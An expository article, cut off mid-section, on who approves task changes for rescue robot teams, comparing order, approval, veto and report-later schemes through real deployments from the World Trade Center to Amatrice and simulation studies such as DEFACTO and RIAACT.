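# Operator approval of task changes in disaster-response robot teams

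## What a change of task means for a rescue robot and who can approve it

Urban search and rescue means locating people in collapsed or damaged buildings, getting them out and giving them first medical care. In the United States, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) funds 28 urban search and rescue teams, called task forces. Each has about 200 members, according to Michigan Public (2025), most of them from firefighting and others including paramedics, doctors and engineers. FEMA's *Fiscal Year 2026 National Urban Search and Rescue Response System* (2026) reports that the system's crews searched or assessed 5,075 structures in 2025 and rescued or assisted 208 people. That is about 24 structures for every person helped, so much of the job is deciding where to look next.

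Robots joined this work at the World Trade Center in September 2001. Robin Murphy, who led one of the four robot teams there, explains in *Trial by Fire* (2004) why rescuers wanted them. A small robot could go 5 to 20 metres into the rubble, while a camera on a pole reached about 2. It could enter gaps too small for a person or a dog, and places that were still burning or likely to collapse. Larger spaces can stay closed to people for up to eight hours while specialists check them, but a robot can look around in the meantime. Responders used robots for the same reasons at a burnt-out apartment block in Essen, Germany, in 2022. Surmann, Daun and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons from robot-assisted disaster response deployments by the German Rescue Robotics Center* that the authorities had banned entry and nobody knew for certain what was inside.

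A robot at a disaster site has a task, such as searching a gap, filming a staircase or carrying a radio relay to the second floor. Task reallocation means moving a task from one robot to another, or giving a robot a different task during the mission. Tasks may need to be reallocated after a discovery, a breakdown or a change in priorities.

### The chain of command

One official, the incident commander, runs the whole response. Under the U.S. Fire Administration's *Field Operations Guide* (2016), the commander sets the objectives and priorities and approves a plan for each operational period, which lasts twelve hours in the guide's example. On a large incident, an operations section chief carries out the plan through supervisors, who each oversee part of the site or a particular function and assign the tasks.

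A search and rescue task force fits into this chain as a unit. The *Urban Search and Rescue Standard* (2023) from EMAP, a nonprofit that certifies such teams, sets the reporting line within the task force. A technical search specialist, who works with equipment such as listening devices and thermal cameras, reports to a search team manager. The manager reports to the task force leader, who reports to incident command.

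Robot crews have mostly joined disaster responses as guests of other response teams. At the World Trade Center, the task forces that took them along chose the robots and operators and were responsible for their safety. After the 2021 condominium collapse in Surfside, Florida, a drone team from Florida State University worked for Florida Task Force 1, which worked under Miami-Dade Fire Rescue, according to Texas A&M (2021). A separate Texas A&M account (2021) reports that the drone team delivered maps three to seven times a day, depending on what incident command needed.

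Surmann and colleagues describe a fuller chain of command for robot teams, which the German center uses in its exercises. A firefighter commands the mission. Drone units report directly to that commander, while the ground robots have their own group leader, also a firefighter. Each robot has a developer as its operator and a safety officer. In all these chains the operator sits near the bottom. If a robot's software proposes a new task, an operator who receives the proposal may well lack authority over everything the task would affect.

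### Where, which task, and how to move

People often run together three decisions that belong to different hands. The World Trade Center response kept them visibly apart.

The incident commander, or an officer with delegated authority, decides where a robot crew may work. In New York, the crews waited at a forward station with their robots switched on until someone had declared an area safe for people to enter, and an escort then took them onto the pile. Rescuers there chose the robot's task. In the first two days, a crew would talk to a sector chief or another authority on the pile, who directed it to a particular void. An operator controlled each robot's movements directly by remote control (teleoperation), and a second crew member usually handled the tether or safety rope.

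"Autonomous" can describe a robot that chooses its own tasks or one that only drives itself. When a robot drives itself to a point a person picked on a map, only its movement is automated. Software could also pick the next room and leave a person to drive the robot there. *MOSAIC* (2026), a software framework for mixed robot teams, separates task choice from movement. At the driver level, an operator steers a robot directly. At the task level, the operator sends it to a position, triggers a ready-made behaviour or supplies a measuring point, and the robot does the driving. A reader can therefore learn little about who chose the tasks from the share of a mission that ran without teleoperation.

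### Four ways to authorize a change

Once a crew has permission to work somewhere, a change of task can be authorized in four ways. Fire services already use all four between people, and the *Field Operations Guide* has a parallel for each.

The oldest way to change a robot's task is to order the change. A person notices the need, decides, and commands the robot, much as a supervisor assigns tasks to a crew. This method puts the heaviest load on the radio link, because the person can act only on what the robots send, so every robot must continuously transmit video, sound and battery readings. It also requires nearly constant attention from the person, and more with each added robot.

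Under approval, the robot's software proposes a change and makes it only if a person agrees. Search crews work the same way when a thorough search requires them to force their way into a building, which they may do only on the incident commander's authority. The communication link has to carry a short proposal, perhaps with a picture or sound clip to help the operator judge it, and an even shorter reply. These requests interrupt the operator at times the operator does not choose. *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (2022) describes an interface for supervising robot teams in which the supervisor must give a go or no-go before a robot is sent into a cave, although the launch itself is automatic.

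With a veto, the robot announces a task change, waits for a set time and goes ahead unless someone stops it. Similarly, a safety officer at a disaster site can halt an unsafe act without having to approve every safe one. To stop the change, the operator must receive the announcement and get a "no" back to the robot before the time runs out. An operator who agrees doesn't have to do anything, but someone has to watch during every waiting period because a missed announcement counts as consent.

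Last, the robot can decide and report later. An operations section chief does much the same when making "expedient changes" to the commander's plan and then telling the commander. The robot doesn't need a communication link when it decides, but it needs one eventually so it can report. This takes almost none of the operator's attention at the time, but may take a good deal afterwards, when the operator has to work out what the robots did and whether to override it with a new command.

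A system can combine several of these approaches. The software in *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* requests approval before a launch but retries a failed task several times on its own before reporting the failure to the supervisor. It is better to choose an approach for each kind of task change than to choose one for the whole robot.

Surmann and colleagues estimate that during the Essen deployment the robot had a good enough WiFi connection for about 70% of its time inside the building. A second, stronger radio kept up the basic driving commands more reliably. The share of proposals that would get a prompt answer may not match the 70% figure, because concrete blocks radio in particular places. A robot therefore tends to lose its link for a whole stretch of the route, which may be the stretch where it finds something. The only wireless robot on the rubble in the rescue phase at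 the World Trade Center lost its connection seven minutes into its run, and its crew never got it back.

### A voice behind a wall

An invented example shows how the four arrangements work. Robot A is halfway along a corridor in a damaged office building when its microphone picks up a sound from behind the left-hand wall, which its software classifies as a human voice. Robot B is searching a storeroom nearby. B has ten minutes of battery left and needs seven to drive out, so it has three to spare.

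The two robots can exchange messages, and each computes a bid, a number for how well it could do the new task of finding the voice. B is closer to the gap that leads behind the wall but could not get back out, so A has the better bid. The sensible change is for A to go to the voice, B to drive out, and the unfinished halves of the corridor and storeroom to go back on the search list. The space behind the wall lies inside the area that the incident commander has opened to robots. If it were outside that area, an operator's approval would not be enough under any of the four arrangements.

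In the middle column of the table, the operator's answer takes effect two minutes after A detects the voice, because either the relays are slow or the operator is busy with another robot. In the last column, both robots are out of contact, meaning they cannot exchange messages with the operator.

| Arrangement | Working link | Two-minute delay | No link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | The operator hears the voice, sees B's battery reading and redirects both, if those two feeds are on the screen. | A drives on, away from the voice. B keeps searching and has one minute to spare when the order arrives. | Nobody outside hears the voice. A finishes the corridor. B searches until its battery dies. |
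| Approval | The operator plays the sound clip and says yes within seconds. | Both robots wait. B leaves with one minute to spare. | The proposal reaches nobody, so nothing changes. B's battery dies in the storeroom. |
| Veto, with a 30-second window | The operator lets the time run out, or stops A because a human crew is already behind the wall. | The robots leave after 30 seconds. A "no" arrives 90 seconds after that and can only serve as an override. | No objection can arrive. The robots leave after 30 seconds. |
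| Report later | The robots leave at once. The operator reads the report and can override. | The robots leave at once. Any override comes two minutes late. | The robots leave at once. B delivers the report when it drives back into radio range. |

Requiring an operator's approval and giving the operator a veto work similarly while the radio works, but differently when it fails. If no reply arrives, a robot that needs approval doesn't change task, while a robot subject to a veto does, without being able to tell whether the operator agreed or never got the message. A designer can solve this by making the robot wait for confirmation that the announcement reached the operator's screen, but a robot out of contact would then be as stuck as one waiting for approval.

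What the robots do while they wait for an answer matters nearly as much as who gives it. In *MOSAIC*, a robot that needs the operator's input on where to measure suspends its own mission until the input comes. Waiting does little harm to A, but B can no longer get out after four minutes, so approval at that point is useless. Extending the veto window to two and a half minutes would give a late "no" time to arrive, but would leave B thirty seconds. It would probably be better to split the change in two, letting B go home without approval because there is hardly anything for a person to judge, and asking the operator only about A.

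The fastest arrangement is not necessarily the best one. If the voice came from a rescuer's radio, under "report later" A has left its corridor for nothing, and the operator's map still shows A searching there until B gets out. How often that would happen depends on how well the software recognizes what it hears, and Murphy has long been sceptical about this. "We don't know how to model what we're looking for," she told Robotics 24/7, in *Champlain Towers Collapse Demonstrates Need for Disaster-Response Robots, Says Expert*. A robot can propose a new task only in response to events that somebody prepared its software to notice, and she has seen something unexpected at every disaster she has attended. She said that in the first phase of a response, people want to see through the robot in real time and don't want full autonomy, "if ever".

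### How much each kind of evidence can bear

Real deployments involve an actual chain of command, rubble and consequences, but they are few and short. In the rescue phase at the World Trade Center, crews took robots out on eight shifts, used them on four and searched eight voids, for an average of under seven minutes each. No one knows afterwards what a robot missed, either. One video from the site showed three sets of remains. The searchers identified one, and firefighters in Florida found the others only when they went through the tapes. A bigger drawback for studying the approval of task changes is that people chose the robots' tasks. In Essen, the crew did not even use autonomous driving between waypoints, because they doubted how it would perform on loose ground. Real deployments are therefore most useful as evidence about command and radio, and provide very little evidence about how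 operators treat a machine's proposals.

Competitions have some advantages over deployments as evidence. The organizers know where every object is, the teams face the same course, and software often chooses the tasks. But the rules also fix the human's role. The DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US military research agency's contest in tunnels and caves, allowed each team a single supervisor, and some competitions since 2023 have forbidden people even to confirm a machine's proposal. Surmann and colleagues reviewed the main rescue-robot competitions and found none that placed the teams in a realistic command structure. In all of them, the developers operated their own robots. Unlike a firefighter, a developer who approves a proposal knows how the software arrived at it and has no commander to consult.

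Exercises do include commanders. The German center has run one every six months since 2018, with firefighters commanding the response to a staged building collapse or industrial accident. Each mission lasts about half an hour, whereas one robot crew at the World Trade Center worked a twelve-hour shift in which it searched for 13 minutes and waited for most of the rest. An exercise can therefore show whether a chain of command works, but it is a poor guide to how a tired operator handles a sudden proposal in the middle of the night.

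Simulation is the only setting where an experimenter can repeat the same scenario, with the same voice and failing battery, a hundred times and change only the delay. It is therefore the best source for comparing approval with veto and measuring how much of the operator's attention each requires. However, simulated radios fail only in ways that somebody programmed, operators know that nobody is under the rubble, and the robots are easier to work with. *The Current State and Future Outlook of Rescue Robotics*, a survey of the field, warns that research robots may not match the robustness, speed and ease of use that rescue work demands. A saving of thirty seconds per decision in simulation may disappear at a real site if the robot has sunk into wet ash.

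## Real deployments from the World Trade Center to Amatrice, 2001–2016

People drove every robot in the deployments described here, and they changed the robots' tasks by talking to one another. Because no software proposed task changes, these deployments can't show how operators respond to such proposals, but they do show who had to agree before a robot got a new task and how busy the crew already was when a change was being considered. Most of the evidence comes from real disasters, but some findings on how operators drive and search come from training exercises.

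### Requests for a robot in New York

The robot crews at the World Trade Center worked through the Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue (CRASAR), a new organization under John Blitch, a retired army officer. According to David Platt's *The Use of Robots as a Search Tool*, New York City's Office of Emergency Management asked CRASAR directly for help. This detail needs some caution, because Platt led an army team that joined on 24 September and Murphy considers his article inaccurate about the days before that.

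After the first two days, the authorities formally controlled access to the pile, and the robots mostly went out with FEMA task forces. When a task force asked for a robot, CRASAR supplied one along with its operators. At the end of each shift, the outgoing task force briefed the next one about the area, and the incoming task force requested whatever robot it thought would suit.

Task forces chose robots partly using criteria that no robot could have computed. A robot had to fit in the luggage bay or on a seat of the bus that ran the four miles from the rescuers' base. FEMA teams turned down the Packbot, which would have moved better in the larger voids, because it was still obviously a prototype. They also wanted operators with rescue experience, because rescuers had to leave the search to look after a novice on the pile. A bid based on distance and battery charge, like those in the corridor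 example, would have included none of these factors.

Searchers sometimes sent a robot because there was too little time to get approval for a person to enter. In one case, a crane operator uncovered a network of three tunnels, and the searchers had 20 minutes to explore it before the cranes restarted and everyone had to leave. A rescuer could have crawled in, but getting the permits for a safe entry would have taken longer than that. The crew sent the Solem, a 15-kilogram wireless robot that could go in without those permits and was much faster than the shoebox-sized ones that did most of the searching.

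Rescuers had walked away several times from robots that were not ready, so the robot crews learned to keep the machines switched on. Once in place, a crew could then get a picture from inside a void less than two minutes after a search specialist asked for one. Any scheme for approving a robot's proposals has to compete with that speed. The long waits came before anyone could get onto the rubble pile. The site was so dangerous that whole search teams often spent a 12-hour shift without starting a technical search.

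The clearest task reallocation of the response happened on the night of 18 September. Two operators took two robots to a void in Tower 2 with a Virginia task force. The first robot failed after about six and a half minutes, so they sent the second into the same void, and it failed after about the same time. Two of the crew then fetched a spare from the base and used its parts to repair both robots. The task force that had asked for the search was at the void, so nobody had to radio for permission to swap robots.

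People seem to have been better at choosing tasks than at driving the robots. Murphy and Casper (2002), in *Human-Robot Interactions in Robot-Assisted Urban Search and Rescue*, found that errors in controlling the robots were more common than errors about where to use them. This fits the World Trade Center tapes, in which the robot spent about 9% of an average run stuck on top of a piece of rubble or in the wrong configuration for the terrain. This is a reason to automate driving before task choice, but not a very strong one, because analysts can see when a robot gets stuck but can't count the voids that nobody thought of searching.

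### Two people for each robot

Before 2001, researchers assumed that one person could operate a robot and that the challenge was to have one person drive two or more. Experience in rubble showed that one robot needed two or more people, as Murphy recalls in CRASAR's *The Legacy of 9/11 for Disaster Robotics* (2016).

Each tethered robot needed a second person to handle the tether. On an average run in New York, this person pulled on it about eight times to stop it tangling and about nine more times to help the robot over an obstacle or deeper into the rubble, which is more than two pulls a minute. Even the wireless Solem needed a second person to handle its safety rope.

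Searching through the robot's camera was as hard as driving the robot. In exercises held before the attacks, in buildings that were being demolished, Murphy's team had seen that a person could do both at the same time but might drive straight past a victim in front of the camera. The camera has a narrow lens and sits a few centimetres above the ground, in a place where nothing has its usual shape.

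In *Moonlight in Miami*, Burke (2004) recorded and analysed the communication of five operators during a disaster response exercise. When the operators had trouble forming or keeping a picture of the scene, they turned to their teammates. They talked mainly about how the robot's camera images fitted what the team already knew about the site, and about where to search. Burke concluded that searching with a robot is a team task and that search teams need a shared mental model of how to do it. The sample is small, but the finding agrees with the video from New York, in which searchers missed two sets of remains even on repeated viewing.

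An operator who has to approve a task change faces the same difficulty. To judge whether robot A should leave its corridor for the voice behind the wall, the operator has to know where the wall is, what lies behind it and who has already searched there. In Miami, operators got that kind of information from the people around them. A proposal that includes only a picture from the robot's camera lacks this context, so the picture is hard to interpret. Attaching a map and showing the proposal to a second person would help, though the answer would then take as long as a short conversation. CRASAR summarizes Burke's later doctoral work as showing that two heads are nine times better than one, but doesn't explain what the nine measures.

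### When the link failed

At the World Trade Center, the crews lost a wireless robot, the Solem, during a search of the tunnels. Its video dropped out intermittently for a total of 1 minute 40 seconds. The robot was on its way back, about ten metres from the entrance, when it lost its connection permanently. The crew tried to pull it out by its safety rope, but the rope broke.

Murphy later said in a talk that the robot's antennas had shorted across some reinforcing steel, according to EHS Today's *What Roboticists Learned From 9/11 Search and Rescue Efforts*. She argued that robots need enough intelligence to identify such a problem. The Solem had no onboard computer, so it could do nothing once it lost contact. Backing up a short way to where the radio last worked would have been worth trying. An operator's approval would probably have added little, because the move would have committed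 no other robot and covered only ground the Solem had just crossed.

Tethered robots had a different problem. One was on its way back up to street level from a boiler room when its tether caught on steel bars. It had found a promising void, so rescue workers immediately shored up the opening and went in, collecting the robot on their way. The robot's discovery had changed the workers' task, which is the usual reason for sending a robot.

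Radiation at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant made it far harder to send people in. The earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 had cut all power to the plant, and hydrogen explosions then badly damaged three reactor buildings. *Emergency Response to the Nuclear Accident at the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Plants* (Nagatani, Kiribayashi, Okada et al., 2012) describes how a Japanese research team prepared Quince, a stair-climbing rescue robot, for work inside. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), sent the team an official, urgent mission proposal. The team then fitted the robot with devices for installing a water gauge in a reactor building's basement to measure the depth of the flooding. Meanwhile, TEPCO's prospective operators practised driving in a laboratory. One robot reached the plant on 20 June.

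TEPCO both requested the work and supplied the drivers, so the chain was shorter than in New York, where a task force, CRASAR and an operator were all involved. But a robot's equipment also limited the tasks it could do. Tohoku University's *Disaster response robot "Quince"* describes several specialized versions that worked in the reactor buildings. A robot equipped for one job may be no use for another, even if it is nearby and fully charged, and changing its task may mean taking it back to the workshop.

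Quince trailed a communication cable, which its operator had to manage along with the robot. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the control screen showed seven camera feeds, including one of the cable winder and one of the radiation meter. It also displayed the robot's tilt, leg positions and direction of travel, the length of cable released, and the air temperature and humidity. A single operator would have had to consider any proposed new task while monitoring all of this.

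The developers redesigned the later robots to connect to a wireless network in case the cable breaks, since there is then no other way to steer them, according to the trade article *Over Rough and Smooth*. These robots also carry a collector for radioactive dust and a 3D scanner. They adjust their own flippers for stairs and other surfaces, while the operator tells them where to go. If both the cable and the wireless connection fail, the operator can no longer direct them.

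### New tasks between sorties in Italy

Two earthquakes in May 2012 wrecked historic buildings in Mirandola, in northern Italy. The national fire corps asked NIFTi, a European research project on human-robot teams, to inspect two churches there in late July. The job was to assess damage and check on works of art, so there was less time pressure than in New York. It was still dangerous. A collapsing roof had killed two firefighters in the town, and the military had closed the centre to anyone without authorisation, according to WiredGov (2012).

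Kruijff, Tretyakov and colleagues (2012), in *Rescue Robots at Earthquake-Hit Mirandola, Italy*, describe a chain of command that the team designed to match responsibility and, ultimately, legal liability. A fire corps officer commanded the mission. The researchers, the fire corps and representatives of the church and of cultural heritage agreed on each target. The plan had allowed the crew to set new targets with an expert's help while a robot was out, but in practice they always fixed the targets beforehand. During a ground robot's run, a mission specialist still told the driver which objects to inspect and when to stop. The two sat side by side at the command post, so the specialist could ask for small changes just by speaking to the driver.

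The team saved bigger changes for the next sortie. A drone usually went first. The team watched its video, named landmarks such as "column 4", discussed with the firefighters what to look at next, and then sent in the ground robot. The drone and the ground robot never worked in the same area at the same time, partly because of dust and the shared radio network, and partly because the team used each sortie to decide what to look at in the next.

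After the first flights in the church of San Francesco, the drone's video made it look as if a ground robot could get from the western aisle into the nave and drive close to the altar. The ground robot's second run showed that it couldn't. It filmed the altar from where it was, and the team planned another drone flight to record the view from above the nave. People had made the mistake despite having time to study the video, and software that proposed routes from the same pictures might well have made it too. The ground robot's view revealed the mistake, and an operator could not have obtained that view by studying a proposed route more closely.

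Three people ran the ground robot at Mirandola: a driver, a mission specialist and someone who maintained the computers and the network. The drone had a pilot, a mission specialist and a safety officer from the fire corps. The driver and the pilot still suffered from what Kruijff and colleagues call cognitive overload. The driver got a rest whenever the robot stopped for an inspection, but the pilot never got one. Metal bars in the church disturbed the drone's compass and made it turn suddenly, and dust from the propellers hid the drone from view. Flights there averaged no more than five minutes, but by the end of them the pilot was so stressed that he repeatedly hit the entrance door on landing and broke three propellers.

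When inspecting the cathedral's bell tower, the pilot planned to hold the drone in place by satellite positioning and then aim the camera, but wind forced him to fly by hand. Shortly before landing, he noticed that the camera had been facing upwards and had filmed the wrong part of the tower, so he had to make a second approach. The first four minutes of the six-minute flight were almost useless. A pilot occupied with flying by hand should not also have to judge proposals for other robots. The mission specialist is a better choice, although at Mirandola the drone's specialist soon left his distant seat to stand beside the pilot as an extra observer.

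Four years later, part of this sequence took place in a single day. After the August 2016 earthquake in Amatrice, central Italy, the fire brigade asked TRADR, a European project that built on NIFTi's work, to survey two more churches. *Deployment of Ground and Aerial Robots in Earthquake-Struck Amatrice in Italy* (Kruijff-Korbayová, Freda and colleagues) reports that ten researchers arrived within 48 hours with two ground robots and three drones, and worked under a senior fire brigade commander.

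At each church, a drone first inspected the only entrance the ground robots could use. At San Francesco the view was good enough, and both ground robots went inside, one for four hours and the other for half an hour. At Sant'Agostino the entrance looked too risky, so the team used the ground robots to scan the exterior and sent a small drone inside instead. In both cases, people used one robot's pictures to decide another robot's task. Kruijff-Korbayová and colleagues write "we decided" for the first church and "the decision was not to enter" for the second. A later designer would want to know whether the fire commander made the choice, approved it or left it to the researchers, but neither phrase makes this clear.

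The small drone had to enter Sant'Agostino through a hole in the roof, out of its pilot's sight. The two larger drones hovered outside and filmed it from different angles, while an assistant watched their video and guided the pilot in and out by voice. The flight took 25 minutes. All three drones then photographed the exterior. The ground robots in San Francesco also helped each other. According to TRADR, one gave the other's driver an outside view in a tight space where the connection was unreliable. Robots took on new roles during this operation to help one another, which had not happened at Mirandola, and people arranged all of these changes by voice.

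### What the after-action analyses recommended

An after-action analysis examines what happened in a deployment or exercise and what should change. The table groups the main recommendations and lessons from New York and the two Italian deployments by what they would change.

| Analysis | Authority over tasks | Crew and control | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Center (Murphy) | Use a robot much as rescuers use a search dog: people choose the void, and the operator takes the robot from one to the next. Do not aim for full autonomy in the near term. | Help a tired operator to see and to search. Record the video so that commanders and rescue crews can watch it. | Robots small enough to carry in backpacks, with colour cameras, two-way sound, waterproofing and a safety rope. A communication cable for wireless robots. |
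| Mirandola (Kruijff and colleagues) | None on who decides. | Let someone other than the pilot control the camera. Use only functions the crew has tested. Show crews the earlier video of the place their robot is in. | Drones that hold their position when no command arrives, and that give the pilot better warning of obstacles. |
| Amatrice (Kruijff-Korbayová and colleagues) | None. | None, though the three-drone flight was "a particular highlight". | Steadier ground robots. Longer battery life and more data storage for the small drone. |

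In *Unitization for portability of emergency response surveillance robot system*, Kawatsuma, Mimura and Asama (2017) concluded from experience with another robot at Fukushima that emergency robots must be easy to transport.

Only Murphy's analysis covers authority in any detail. She rejected releasing hundreds of small robots to search the rubble and report to a single operator, partly because it would not work physically and partly because it doesn't fit how rescuers are organized. In a rescue operation, several people check a finding before anyone acts on it, and a robot that reports to one operator bypasses them. She also pointed out that rescue workers did not trust full autonomy, and that robots would not succeed in this field without the workers' acceptance.

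The Italian reports contain little about authority over tasks, but that doesn't show it is unimportant, because robotics researchers wrote most of the reports for other robotics researchers. The people who made the decisions were also within talking distance of those who drove the robots, and they had hours or days to agree. Deciding who may approve a change becomes difficult when a machine proposes it and the person with authority is somewhere else, and neither was true in the Italian churches.

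By September 2016, Murphy had counted 49 disasters in 17 countries where responders had used robots since the World Trade Center attack. They used ground robots in 24 of them. In her view, the most important discovery was that responders preferred direct remote control for almost every task, even with drones and robot boats. They wanted to be able to say "Let's look over there" and have the robot go. Researchers had instead expected a robot to take an order, go off and return when it had finished. Murphy still held this view in 2025, when she told Uncrewed Systems Technology that the need for people and robots to cooperate was one of the field's biggest research findings.

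Her count is much broader than any single field report. It is good evidence of what responders wanted from the robots they had, but weaker evidence that they would turn down a useful proposal from a robot, because hardly any of them had worked with one that could make proposals. They liked teleoperation largely because it made changing tasks easy, since the person who had the idea was watching the video and could tell the driver. That requires a working link and enough people to watch and drive every robot, which at Amatrice meant ten researchers for five robots.

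## Disaster exercises with planning software, 2004–2018

Researchers hoped that planning software would let fewer people direct more machines, and around 2004 they began to test the idea in disaster exercises. The teams were simulated fire engines in Los Angeles, and either simulated drones or human volunteers running around a university campus with phones in Britain. Unlike robots, the volunteers could argue with instructions. Because none of the tests used physical robots, the results are evidence about how people deal with a machine's plans, but not about radios, dust or batteries.

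### Who decides about the next fire

A group at the University of Southern California built DEFACTO, a system for training incident commanders, in consultation with Los Angeles firefighters. The city's fire department already trained commanders with simulations, but ran them by hand. *The DEFACTO System* (Schurr, Marecki and colleagues, 2005) describes a commander at a desk in front of a projected disaster, with an assistant taking notes and other firefighters at the back of the room playing their parts over the radio. The firefighters had to come off duty for this. "It's so costly to have large exercises," Captain Ron Roemer said in USC Viterbi's *Computer Science Thesis Helps Train Firefighters* (2007). DEFACTO replaced the people at the back of the room with software. Its motivating scenario was an airliner shot down on approach to Los Angeles International Airport, which could start fires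 in many places at once.

Each simulated fire engine has its own program, called a proxy, which exchanges messages with the other proxies and chooses the engine's task. The proxies share out the fires by passing tokens. Each token stands for one task and carries a threshold, the minimum ability an engine needs to take the task on. A proxy that receives a token keeps it if its engine meets the threshold and otherwise passes it on. If keeping the token would give the engine more work than it can handle, the proxy keeps the tasks its engine does best and passes on the rest. The proxies don't compare abilities across engines as an auction compares bids, so a fire goes to the first engine that is good enough and free, even if a better one is nearby.

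The designers then had to settle when the proxies should pass a decision to the commander. They started from *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002), which defined a transfer-of-control strategy as a planned sequence for passing a decision from one decider to another. For example, software might try first, then hand over to one person, then to a second person if the first can't decide. The sequence can also include changes to what the software has arranged with its teammates, so that they lose less while they wait. DEFACTO applied such sequences to a whole team. The table lists the four strategies that the researchers compared, under descriptive names.

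| Strategy | What happens when a building catches fire |
|---|---|
| Team only | The proxies pass the task among themselves. The commander has no part in it. |
| Human only | The task goes straight onto the commander's list and waits there until the commander assigns an engine. |
| Engine first | A single proxy considers the task. If its engine can't take it on immediately, the task goes to the commander. |
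| Team first | The task goes through all the proxies and reaches the commander only if none of them takes it. |

Under each of these strategies, the software either assigns engines to a fire itself or leaves the decision to the commander, who can assign engines only to the fires handed over. The commander never approves or vetoes an assignment that the software has proposed. The two mixed strategies limit how many decisions need the commander's attention, whereas approval sends every proposal to a person, including the ones that anybody would accept.

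### When the commander's help lowered the score

Before the trials, the researchers worked out mathematically when it should pay to involve a person. Schurr, Marecki and colleagues, in *The Future of Disaster Response*, take the value of a decision as its quality minus the cost of waiting for it. If the decision comes at time *t*, that is

Q(*t*) − W(*t*)

where Q is the quality and W the accumulated cost of delay. Nobody knows beforehand when a person will answer, so the value of asking is an average of this quantity over all the possible answering times, with each time weighted by its probability.

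For a whole team they simplified. Suppose there are *N* engines and *F* fires, each engine deals with one fire per time step, and each fire that is still waiting costs one point per step. If the software's decisions have quality *q*, the team-only strategy is worth, over *T* steps,

Σ (from *t* = 1 to *T*) of [*Nq* − (*F* − *Nt*)]

The commander changes three things. Decision quality rises to a higher value, *q*ₕ. The number of engines at work falls to *n*, because a person can keep only so many in mind, and *n* levels off however many engines there are. And nothing happens until step *h*, when the commander's first decisions arrive, while all the fires go on costing points. The human-only strategy is then worth

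Σ (from *t* = *h* to *T*) of [*nq*ₕ − (*F* − *n*(*t* − *h*))] − *F*(*h* − 1)

An invented example with 60 fires and five time steps shows the trade-off. The commander starts one step late, and decision quality is 1 for the software and 6 for the commander. With four engines, of which the commander keeps three busy, human-only scores −210 and team-only −220, so the commander does better. With ten engines, of which the commander keeps five busy, human-only scores −150 and team-only −100, because the five idle engines and the late start outweigh the commander's better decisions.

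Three volunteers, whom Schurr and colleagues do not describe as firefighters, then played the commander. The fire department influenced the work through advice, demonstrations and training exercises, after which Schurr, Patil and Pighin changed the displays and the difficulty and scale of the training scenarios, among other things. In the trial, each volunteer tried to save a simulated city with 4, 6 or 10 fire engines, under each of the three strategies that involve a person. Each volunteer ran every combination three times for 15 minutes, which made 27 runs and, with two hours of practice, took about nine hours. The score was the number of buildings saved.

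With four engines, the strategies that involved a person did better than the team-only strategy, which saved about 50 buildings. With ten engines, team-only did better than every other strategy for two of the three volunteers. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers had found that human involvement always helped, a conclusion Schurr and colleagues now called preliminary.

When the team grew from four engines to six, the software on its own saved more buildings, but two of the volunteers, surprisingly, saved fewer under both mixed strategies. Their scores recovered when the team had ten engines.

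Schurr and colleagues attributed the sharp drop to how the volunteers distributed the engines. In this simulator, several engines on one fire put it out faster and more reliably, but with six engines the volunteers sent fewer to each fire than with four. The volunteers made effective use of about as many engines in both cases, and Schurr and colleagues judged that they had not given fewer orders, so neither factor explained the drop. The model had wrongly assumed that a commander's decisions stay equally good as the team grows.

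The explanation fits most of the figures, but under the team-first strategy, one of the two volunteers whose scores fell gave a total of 116 orders with four engines and only 58 with six. The software may have left fewer fires to deal with, or the volunteer may have fallen behind, but the totals can't show which.

Three people are too few to establish the team size at which a commander starts to hurt performance. Every run also started with the same fires in the same places, so the volunteers could learn the scenario. If they did, practice should have raised the scores of the strategies that involved them, which makes the result at ten engines more convincing. The researchers suggested that a trainer first let a commander run four engines alone, compare the score with the software's, and let only the better commanders make decisions for larger teams.

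The commander's display also matters. The volunteers worked from a flat map with a task list, but DEFACTO also has a 3D view of the streets. In a separate test, Schurr and colleagues asked 20 people who knew the campus to find a building in screenshots. This took an average of 29.3 seconds with the map and 17.1 seconds with the 3D view. They also asked people to assign fire engines to two burning buildings using the map, then showed them the same scene in 3D, and 90% changed their assignment. The test did not establish that the second assignments were better, and being asked to look again may itself lead people to change their minds. Even so, approval is a weak safeguard if nine out of ten people would reverse it after a second look.

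### Orders that come late or do harm

DEFACTO's strategies determined who made each decision and fixed the order of handovers in advance, but the team could not change a decision once the commander had made it. By 2007 Schurr was interested in what happens when people and software agents disagree. He told USC Viterbi that people did better than small groups of agents but barely better than large ones. He said this was true even when the agents' proposal was not the best available, because the disagreement ended in a compromise, and that "even wrong decisions can lead to better results."

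Schurr, Marecki and Tambe built DEFACTO's successor, RIAACT (Resolving Inconsistencies in Adjustable Autonomy in Continuous Time), to handle disagreements between the commander and the software. When the commander's decision conflicts with the one the software predicts will work best, the team can wait while the software resolves the disagreement, if the likely gain is worth the delay. If the software has passed the decision about a fire to a commander who doesn't answer, it can take the decision back at any moment and let the team act. Older methods divided time into fixed steps, which made planning slower and the timing of handovers less accurate.

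This is close to a veto with the roles reversed, since the software flags a problem and delays the person's order. In the corridor example, an operator might tell robot B to search another room for five minutes when B has only three to spare. A system like RIAACT could ask the operator about the order while there was still time for an answer, and send B home if none came. An ordinary approval scheme would not catch the error, because the dangerous order comes from the person whose approval is supposed to prevent such errors.

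One objection to this method is that the software has to determine which of two decisions is better. It can calculate this when the question is about a battery, or in a simulator where fires spread by programmed rules. On a real site, the commander may have sent a robot to an odd place because a neighbour said that a family lived there. Software without this information would classify the order as a mistake, and disputing the order would waste time. The method is therefore safest when the disagreement is about something the robot can measure better than the person can.

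### A planner for people on foot

The British project ORCHID studied teams in which people and software share control. *A Disaster Response System based on Human-Agent Collectives* (Ramchurn, Huynh and colleagues, 2016) describes the project's disaster response system, HAC-ER. The system uses reports from the public to assess the disaster, then helps people direct drones and plan the work of responders on the ground.

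The planner for ground responders has a harder problem than DEFACTO's proxies, because each task needs two people with the right combination of skills. As Fischer, Greenhalgh and colleagues explain in *In-the-loop or on-the-loop?*, the planner takes in the positions of the responders and their rescue targets, the responders' health, and a forecast of how a radioactive gas cloud will spread. It then assigns pairs of people to tasks and plans their routes to rescue as many targets as possible with the least walking.

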